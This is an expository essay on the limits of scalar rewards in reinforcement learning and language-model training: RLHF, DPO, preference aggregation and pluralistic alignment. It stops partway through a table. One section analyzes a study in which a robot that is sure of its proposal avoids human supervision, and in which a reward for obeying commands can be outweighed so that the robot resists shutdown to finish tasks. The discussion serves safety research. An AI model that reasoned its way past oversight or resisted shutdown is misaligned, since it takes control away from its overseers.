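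This argument is much weaker than the one against circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences has a reason to make every trade, while the person with two careers may make the swaps but has no reason to. One safeguard is never to accept an option worse than one already given up. The lawyer can then leave for music but will turn down a return to law without the raise. Following this rule requires some memory but not a ranking of law against music.

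The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar answers from philosophers. John Broome thinks that choosing one career over another is also a decision against any worse version of the rejected career. He allows that people may change their minds if they disown the earlier choice, and he doesn't think that ending up worse off is irrational in itself. Chang thinks that committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to stick with it. Others point out that a career takes persistence to succeed, so constant switching defeats its purpose.

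As a defender of completeness can point out, the person then behaves as if music were better than law without the raise. But this apparent preference depends on the order of the offers, and someone with the same goal who started in music could end up with the opposite one. The money pump shows that an agent with an incomplete ranking needs a further rule for acting over time, but not that this rule must be a complete ranking.

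### Ignorance and vagueness

Perhaps one career really is better, but nobody knows enough about both to tell, as is surely true of many hard choices. But people can still weigh the possibilities when they are uncertain. Suppose the right weight on security is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The expected scores are those for a weight of 0.5, so law and music tie and the raise should break the tie. Ignorance explains why neither career seems better, but not why someone would remain undecided after doing this calculation. If ignorance is the whole explanation, a scalar reward can express the goal, and the designer's difficulty is finding that reward.

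Vagueness is a more serious alternative. There may be no fact about which career is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On this view, it is neither true nor false that law is better, whereas if the careers were incomparable it would be false. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the argument from the raise cannot distinguish vagueness from incomparability.

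Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument depends on a principle about comparisons. If it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music, then law has an advantage and must be better. He compares this to a balance, where the slightest tilt shows which object is heavier. Chang replies that the principle is plausible only when the things compared can be measured in a common unit, as weights can. Others have offered counterexamples, so the argument doesn't seem strong enough to rule out incomparability.

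The reward hypothesis faces much the same problem whether the gap comes from vagueness or incomparability. A natural way to model vagueness is to list all the acceptable ways of making "better" precise, and to call a comparison true only if it is true on all of them. If each way is a utility function, the result is a set of utility functions, which can also represent incomparability. In either case, a designer who chooses a single function has to settle something that the goal leaves open.

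### Incomplete preferences in reinforcement learning

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use Chang's work to question the reward hypothesis. They suggest that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and ask how anyone could value a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. They conclude that a reward function can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. They are right about incomparability, but a person can rank walks against breakfasts without first having a common currency for them.

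Abel and colleagues also cite Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. This is a weak objection to the hypothesis, because a goal normally specifies the respect in which options are compared. Options that remain incomparable even with respect to the goal are a harder problem. Abel and colleagues don't propose a replacement for reward, but they advise researchers to be open to other ways of describing goals.

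*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) bases its formal model on a game in which a robot helps a person but has to infer the person's preferences from their choices. The robot has a proposal that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the proposal or switches the robot off.

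If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the proposal being worth 10 or −6, and the status quo is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring is worth 5, because the person accepts the good proposal and rejects the bad one. But suppose the robot is certain the proposal is worth 2 and expects the person to reject it by mistake 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth only 1.8, so the robot acts without asking.

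Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing people to rank incomparable options makes them look as if they make such mistakes. They assume that a person with two utility functions settles each forced choice with a mixture of the two, and that the weight varies randomly from one choice to the next. Applied to the careers, with an average weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, their formula gives these results:

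| Choice | Average mixed scores | How often the person takes law with the raise |
|---|---|---|
| Law with the raise or law | 5.65 and 5.5 | Practically always |
| Law with the raise or music | 5.65 and 5.5 | About 64% of the time |

The average scores are the same in both rows, but the person wavers only when the two functions conflict. A robot that assumes a single utility function and random error will treat the wavering as a series of mistakes. If it is also certain about what the person wants, it will avoid the person's supervision, even though the person has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues make the same criticism of the data used to train language models, because raters usually have to choose one of two answers.

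Their remedy is to let people say that they can't choose, and to have the robot learn several utility functions. In a simulation with two hidden functions, a learning program recovered both from 100 such choices, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. They prove that, with several functions, no alternative is better than deferring to a rational person. But this only rules out better alternatives. Acting at once may be incomparable with deferring, and then the robot has no reason to prefer asking. The guarantees can also fail if the robot and the person have different beliefs about the world.

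The "non-Archimedean" part of the title concerns values that outweigh any amount of another value, as in Hausner's lists. Benavoli and colleagues want a robot that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to cause or prevent the command, and otherwise works well. If the robot gets a bonus of 50 for obeying the current command, whether that is to shut down or to stay on, and 10 for each task, it would resist a shutdown to finish six tasks. An infinite bonus would prevent this but would also make the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8. A list with obedience first and task value second avoids both problems.

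The argument doesn't show that safety requires such lists. If the number of tasks has a known limit, a large enough finite bonus works, as Benavoli and colleagues' formula implies. Discounting can also make a finite bonus sufficient. If the robot can do one task worth 10 at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, all future tasks together are worth at most 100, so an immediate bonus of 101 is enough when the consequences are certain.

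Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the lists. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But the robot may still be unable to obey a clear command. If checking its off switch once more raises the chance of obeying from 99.99% to 99.999%, a robot that puts obedience first will check the switch before doing any useful work. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to build such a system to future work.

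## How language model training came to use a scalar reward

Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores good answers above bad ones. Developers of language models therefore train a second network to score them, or use a checking program where one exists. Both methods produce a single number. The researchers who developed these methods were mostly trying to avoid writing rewards by hand, and few were defending Sutton's hypothesis.

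### From written rewards to learned ones

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked whether a program could infer an agent's reward from the agent's behavior. They considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, a driver's reward still applies on a new road, where a record of the driver's past turns would be useless.

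Many rewards fit the same behavior. In the puddle grid, an agent that walks through the puddle could have any penalty below 1.71. It could also have a reward of 0 for everything, because every policy would then be optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible heuristic, but the driver's actual reward may not be the one with the widest margin.

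Learning from demonstrations also requires someone who can demonstrate the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. They showed a person pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The person could choose the better clip, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. A neural network learned a reward from these answers while the agent trained on the network's current output. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human feedback.

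When a person couldn't compare two clips, the program discarded the pair. The network still scored both clips, so its scores implied a comparison the person hadn't made.

The method also assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Suppose one clip from the puddle grid shows two dry moves toward the goal, and another shows the agent bumping into a wall twice. Both earn 0, but most people would prefer the first. The network can fit that preference only by learning an extra reward for progress, which may help the agent learn but isn't part of the original task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites later work that instead assumes people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available behavior.

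A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learned rewards as a general way to make agents do what their users intend. A reward model is trained to capture what the user wants, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to achieve it. The plan assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it.

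Leike and colleagues also give a short argument that a suitable reward exists. They consider the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in that set. If such behavior is possible, an agent that maximizes this reward will produce it. This resembles the trivial recipe for rewarding a policy, because whoever computes the reward must already recognize every acceptable history. Leike and colleagues accept that the hard part is learning such a reward from a realistic amount of data. Their argument also depends on judging behavior one history at a time, which isn't possible for every goal.

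### RLHF step by step

OpenAI applied this approach to a general assistant, InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, which had learned to predict text from the internet. ChatGPT was trained with nearly the same method.

1. GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The result serves as the reference model.
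2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's score.

The contractors ranked responses because people can't give a paragraph a meaningful score but can say which of two is better, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

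The reward model turns comparisons into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If they are equal, it is 50%. The option with the higher reward has a probability of 73% if the difference is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

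The formula's predictions can be wrong. Suppose raters prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four. The gap between the scores in each pair is then ln 3, or about 1.10, so A's score is about 2.20 higher than C's and raters should prefer A to C 90% of the time. If they prefer C to A instead, no set of scores can fit all three preferences.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of −ln P(winner over loser). A pair contributes 0.31 if the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

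The gap between two of these scores reflects how consistently raters choose one response over the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities look similar, but they reflect which gambles a person would accept, and raters are not asked about gambles. Suppose 95% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and 60% prefer the sounder of two medical explanations. The gap in reward is 2.94 for spelling and 0.41 for medicine, even if every rater thinks medicine matters far more. Training then treats these gaps as if they measured strength of preference.

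In the last step, the language model π maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses from the model being trained, π. It is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the trained model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, since the trained model might otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

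The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

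| Response | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 28% | 90% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 60% | 61% | 10% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 11% | 0.1% | 0% |

When the penalty is strong, the model still usually gives response B, because B was more likely under the reference model. As β shrinks, the model approaches the policy that maximizes expected reward alone.

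The penalty makes this objective different from the one in Sutton's sentence. It depends on the model's own probabilities, so no fixed score for a response can replace it. The penalty makes a particular mixture of responses the only best policy. A fixed score alone cannot do this, just as it cannot make a mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only best way to play.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward possible for each amount of drift on a safety task and a summarization task. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of that limit. Generating many responses from the original model and keeping the highest-scoring one came close.

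### Dropping the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Solved for the reward, it gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is practically impossible to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. The probability that a rater prefers one response to the other depends only on how much more or less likely each is under the model being trained than under the reference model. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

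Direct preference optimization still uses a scalar reward, implicit in how training changes each response's probability. In the table, with β = 1, response A goes from 10% to 27.7% and response B from 60% to 61.1%. The difference between ln(27.7/10) and ln(61.1/60) is 1, which is how much higher A's reward is than B's. Switching from RLHF to direct preference optimization therefore does not avoid the assumption that one number per response explains the raters' choices.

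*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that every language model is optimal for some reward on its individual tokens, under the same kind of penalized objective. This is another version of the trivial reading of the reward hypothesis. The implicit reward is informative only because training has fitted it to people's comparisons.

### Checkers and rubrics

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides current training after the initial text-prediction stage into imitating example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used about a million examples for imitation, a million preference pairs for preference learning, and 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.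 DeepSeek used verifiable rewards on a larger scale for its reasoning model R1. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude don't publish full details, but Lambert describes their training as many rounds, which can include training specialized models and merging them.

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing the solution of a math problem with the known answer or by running tests on code. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of passing. No rater has to approve of the method, which partly answers Silver and Sutton's complaint about human prejudgment. But qualities the program doesn't test have no effect on the reward, so code that passes earns the same reward whether or not it is readable.

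Many tasks have no such checker. One alternative is a rubric, a written set of grading criteria that a language model applies to each response. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this approach in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a research project connected to Anthropic. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human expert, writing detailed criticism and then giving a score. They aimed to use as few of these expert judgments as possible and let a weaker model do most of the grading.

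Training on the expert's own scores raised the stories' average by 39 points out of 100. With rubrics based on the expert's criticism, the weaker grader achieved up to 35% of that gain with about a fiftieth as many expert judgments. For the experiment plans, rubrics did no better than a plain instruction to grade. Training the grader to reproduce the expert's full written judgments achieved the whole gain with a third as many expert judgments for the stories and a tenth as many for the plans.

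In the story experiments, graders trained only on the expert's scores were much easier to exploit than graders trained on the full criticism. A single number therefore leaves out information a learner can use. But the model that writes the stories still receives only a number, so richer feedback improved the scalar reward but did not replace it.

### One response as a Markov process

Lambert lists the limited expressivity of Markov rewards among the theoretical problems for RLHF. This problem largely disappears within a single conversation, because the state includes all the earlier text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the standard description. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the state. The reward is 0 until the model produces the token that ends the response, and then it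 is the score of the finished text. There is usually no discounting, as in *Hista and Numca* (2026).

The state has to include all the text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the last token alone contains too little of the history to be a Markov state. With the full text as the state, any score of a finished response is a Markov reward, however complicated. *CPGD* (2025) describes another common formulation, in which the whole response is one action and the run ends after it, so there are no earlier steps for the reward to depend on.

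Suppose an editor accepts either American or British spelling as long as it is consistent, and a text uses the word "color" or "colour" and later "gray" or "grey". As with the two doors, no fixed reward for each word could favor both consistent texts over the inconsistent ones. A score for the finished text can be 1 if the spelling is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

Learning from such a score can still be hard, because feedback is as rare as it was for the pole balancer and states almost never repeat. The argument also covers only goals about the text itself. If a model working as an agent deletes a file, the score can reflect the deletion only if whoever computes the score knows about it.

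The objections about multiple objectives and incomparable options don't depend on history, so they still apply. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and these aims can conflict. The contractors put helpfulness first during training, but in the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned a trade-off that its developers didn't endorse. As for incomparable options, Lambert describes an early Anthropic scale with eight levels of preference and no neutral option, which forced raters to favor one response. Training then used only which response they had favored.

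### Goals that span conversations

The history objection also applies when a goal concerns how a model behaves across many conversations. Suppose thousands of people ask for a name for their cat, and the developer wants the model to vary its suggestions. If "Luna" and "Milo" each score 1, always suggesting "Luna" has the same expected reward as an even split. If "Luna" scores 1.01, always suggesting it has a higher expected reward. As with the coin toss between the two bedrooms, no way of scoring single answers can make the even split better than both always suggesting "Luna" and always suggesting "Milo".

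The penalty for drifting helps somewhat to preserve variety, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give as one of its purposes. If two names have equal rewards, the best policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model did. But if the reference model suggested "Luna" nine times out of ten, so will the trained model. Small differences in reward can also overwhelm the penalty. With β = 0.02, a reward that is higher by 0.1 multiplies a name's odds against the other by e⁵, or about 148.

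When Ye and Benton's models were trained on the expert's scores for too long, their outputs collapsed into a narrow range, so the researchers had to choose when to stop. Maximizing expected reward allows this loss of variety, though the grader's tastes or the training algorithm may also have contributed.

The two-door problem also arises with equal treatment. Suppose Ann and Omar ask the same question, and either a brief or a detailed answer is acceptable as long as both people get the same kind. If each answer is scored on its own, any scores that make it optimal to give both people brief answers and also optimal to give both detailed ones make it optimal to give one of each. The developer can avoid this by rewarding only detailed answers, which is often good enough, but this excludes the acceptable option of giving both people brief answers.

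The theorems of Abel and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate concern formal environments, so applying them to language models is an inference. It is a small one, because a developer who scores each response separately is maximizing the same kind of average.

One remedy is to score several responses together. The developer could sample two cat names for the same prompt and give a reward of 1 if they differ. If the model suggests "Luna" with probability p and "Milo" otherwise, the expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when the two names are equally likely. Similarly, the developer could express equal treatment by giving a reward of 1 whenever Ann and Omar get the same kind of answer. In both cases the model still maximizes the expected value of a scalar, so these goals are more an objection to scoring responses one at a time than to Sutton's hypothesis.

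Scoring responses in groups doesn't cover every goal. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests and gives no extra credit for refusing fewer. Like the courier's goal of being on time at least half the time, this goal depends on an exact rate, which a finite group of responses can only approximate, however large it is.

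## What one reward loses of many people's preferences

A reward model learns from many people's comparisons but gives each response a single score, so it has to combine judgments that conflict. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) cite disagreement rates between 23% and 37% among trained raters in early RLHF projects, including InstructGPT. If every pair of responses divided the raters in the same proportion, a split of 87 to 13 would make two raters disagree 23% of the time, and a split of about 3 to 1 would make them disagree 37% of the time. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which averaging helps to remove. But raters also want different things, and in those cases it matters how the reward model combines their answers.

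### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose three raters rank three responses.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. The person who compared jobs on pay, hours and location had the same problem, with three criteria instead of three raters.

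The Bradley–Terry formula gives all three responses the same score. Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so each wins half overall. The fitted model predicts an even split on every pair, although every actual vote is 2 to 1. Because the rewards are equal, training leaves the proportions of the three responses unchanged from the reference model.

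*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring ties, a reward can put responses in the order that majorities prefer if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper also estimates that, with three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide raters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. If at least three raters rank the responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

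A cycle among some responses may not matter much, though. Liu and colleagues describe a case where a fourth response beats each of three responses that form a cycle. A reward that scores the fourth response highest still trains the model to give the majority's favorite. The harder case is when no response beats all the others. If rankings were random, this would also become almost certain as the number of responses grew. But real raters don't rank at random, since nearly all of them prefer a clear answer to gibberish.

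The theorem allows for favorites by giving each response a weight that determines its chance of coming first in a rater's ranking, but its guarantee is then weak. With three raters, if the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the bound is uninformative until there are more than 10¹⁶ responses. Liu and colleagues cite evidence of real cycles outside AI, but how often they occur among good answers to a chatbot's users has to be measured.

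### Counting raters without weighing their reasons

A more ordinary problem is that a single reward loses how strongly people hold their preferences, even when there are only two responses. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The fitted reward is higher for A by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, however mild or strong the preferences are, just as it was for the two medical explanations that divided raters 60:40. If each person in the majority values A at 1 and B at 0, and each person in the minority values B at 5 and A at 0, then A's average value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 5 = 2, but A's reward is still higher.

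*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This saves most users a small inconvenience, but some students no longer learn how they could afford college.

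A user's income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. The term covers anything that affects the ratings but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

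This rule can overturn a majority, for example when 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above A's, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. With only A and B in the data, A's reward was 0.41 higher than B's. The order of two responses by reward therefore depends on which other responses the developer included.

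Raters can also exploit the rule. If the majority pretends to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which matters more if raters care how the chatbot will behave than if they are only paid to rate it.

The Borda count can be a reasonable summary. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when hidden context acts like random error that affects every response in the same way, the fitted reward generally ranks responses by their average value to raters. Otherwise, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee that ranking, because the 60:40 data look the same however strongly people feel. Developers could ask people how much they care, but people can exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

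### From a small majority to nearly every answer

More is lost when the language model trains on the reward. Suppose the reward correctly reflects the 60:40 split between A and B, and the reference model gives each half the time. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 and gives A 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and gives A 98% of the time.

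An uneven reference model changes the result again:

| A's share in the reference model | A's share with β = 1 | A's share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority's preference practically disappears. They attribute it mainly to the reference model, because the penalty for drifting from that model carries its biases into the trained model even when the reward is perfect. When they took pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, a small language model, the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two. They suspect that length is responsible, since each added token lowers a text's probability. That makes the measurement hard to interpret. The same opinion can be worded in many ways, so any one long statement of it can be very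 improbable even if the model often expresses that opinion.

Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for randomness, so that the model maximizes the average of r(x, y) − ln π(y|x). The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 60:40 split regardless of the reference model. At first this also encouraged nonsense, such as a reply that kept repeating the word "thank", because the reward model gives meaningless text some value too. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to text to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability.

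On two small models, this version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%, but the text became somewhat less natural by a standard measure. Although it matched preferences on pairs of responses more closely, its outputs were less varied, as measured by entropy, than those from ordinary RLHF in every setting reported.

Matching the raters' split may not be the right goal either. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, as the raters did, and the model doesn't know who is asking. Always giving A satisfies 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If A is a correct answer and B is a common misconception, matching is clearly worse, because the model would give the wrong answer 40% of the time.

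The case for matching is stronger when every copy of a model faces the same risk. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers a population of agents in which only those that take the rewarded action get copied. One action earns the reward for every agent in 80% of generations, and another does in the remaining 20%. An agent that always takes the first action succeeds 80% of the time, while one that mixes the actions 80:20 succeeds only 68% of the time. But if every agent always takes the first action, the population dies out the first time the other action earns the reward. The population that mixes 80:20 grows fastest in the long run.

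If thousands of coding agents all choose the same software library, one flaw in it would affect all of them. A model that always gives A to users with different tastes doesn't risk failing everyone at once, because some of them will be satisfied on any given day.

On questions of opinion, a response that explains both views may be better than one that picks between them at random. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) treats matching a population's distribution of views as only one form of "pluralistic" alignment, and notes that few papers have tried to train for it. A model that presents several views can still abandon them when the user pushes back, so *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes testing how models respond to pushback in the user's next message.

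### Small groups and the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. A model trained on everyone's combined preferences serves each group of raters less well than the best model for that group alone. The lower bound on this gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the ratings shrinks.

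The theorem proves less than its name suggests. If one group wants short answers and another wants long ones, any single model that can't tell the groups apart will fall short of what at least one of them would have chosen, however the developer trained it. The theorem is more useful for describing which group loses, as an experiment with raters simulated by GPT-4 illustrates. When two groups supplied equal numbers of raters, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the other's 70% of the time. When the first group had ten times as many raters, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

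Their alternative sorts raters into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each one on its raters' choices, and repeats. The language model then trains on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

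| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group's reward | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The fairest comparison is with the second row, because the worst-group method also learned from equal groups. The second group gains 8 points over that row, but the test had only 50 prompts, so this is about four answers. For two other pairs of groups, the gains over the second row were 1 to 3 points. The method probably helps a neglected minority, but much of its apparent advantage comes from comparing it with rewards trained on unbalanced data. A developer could also correct such data by giving the minority's ratings more weight.

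A worst-group objective is closer to a scalar reward than it looks. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) rewrites the lowest group reward as a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that average as low as possible. Suppose the first group values A at 2 and B at 0, the second values A at 0 and B at 1, the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and β = 1. The best worst-group policy gives A a third of the time, so each group gets an average reward of 2/3. Ordinary RLHF finds practically the same policy if the weights are 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. The weighted reward is then 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, and the gap of 0.7 makes B about twice as likely as A.

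A fixed weighted sum is enough to single out this mixture, but only with the penalty for drifting, just as no reward for a night's temperatures alone could single out the coin toss between the two bedrooms. The hard part is finding the groups and the weights.

### Comparing responses without scoring them

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, replaces the single score with a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that if this estimate depends only on the difference between two rewards, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. In general, though, a preference model can represent a cycle.

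Two language models then play a game in which each gives a response, and the model whose response raters would prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in the circle of A, B and C gives each response a third of the time. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other model that gives one response.

This handles cycles, but it can still neglect a minority. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the penalty for drifting is negligible, the equilibrium mixes responses only if no response beats all the others. In the 60:40 example A beats B, so the model always gives A. How strongly people prefer one response to the other still has no effect.

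Nash learning also gives a different result from the Borda count in the example where 40% of raters put A last. It selects A, which beats each rival by 60% to 40%, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward is highest for B, which every rater ranks first or second. Someone who cares about majorities will prefer A, but someone looking for a compromise may prefer B, so representing the votes more accurately doesn't settle which rule is fairer.

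*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, on a text summarization task, Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. The advantage is real but modest, and Nash learning trains models to win comparisons. It also requires developers to solve a harder optimization problem, because each model's target changes as the other learns. Researchers have since proposed many variants, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) lists eight.

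Each player in the game still maximizes the expected value of a number, its chance of winning against the current opponent, but the method no longer has a fixed reward. At the equilibrium in the circle, every response wins exactly half the time, so a reward fixed at that point would no longer favor the even mixture over always giving A.

### Several rewards, or a range of scores

Another approach, called rewarded soups, uses a separate reward for each quality. Developers train one copy of a model on each reward and then average the copies' parameters. They can change each copy's share of the average later without retraining, which gives them some of the control that Vamplew and colleagues wanted.

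Safe RLHF has raters judge helpfulness and harm separately. The model maximizes a reward for helpfulness while keeping its average harm below a limit, and the weight on harm changes during training. Brennan and colleagues show that a fixed weight can fail because, as the value of completing a task grows, it eventually outweighs a rule of conduct, even where people never reward breaking the rule. But a limit on average harm still allows a few very harmful answers if the rest are harmless.

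Having more rewards doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), human experts compared images from a new method for combining rewards with images from older methods. They preferred the new method to an equal merger of four separately trained models 74% of the time, and to joint training on a weighted sum 80% of the time. The new method also beat its closest competitor, a model trained on a single reward, but only 61% of the time. It beat a model trained on a different single reward 74% of the time. Among the older methods, then, the choice of reward seems to have mattered more than the number of rewards. The experiment used images, so it is only suggestive for language models.

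Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response. A response that some raters love and others hate gets a wide range, and one that everybody finds acceptable gets a narrow range. They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to distinguish the two. They then checked whether each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

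| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
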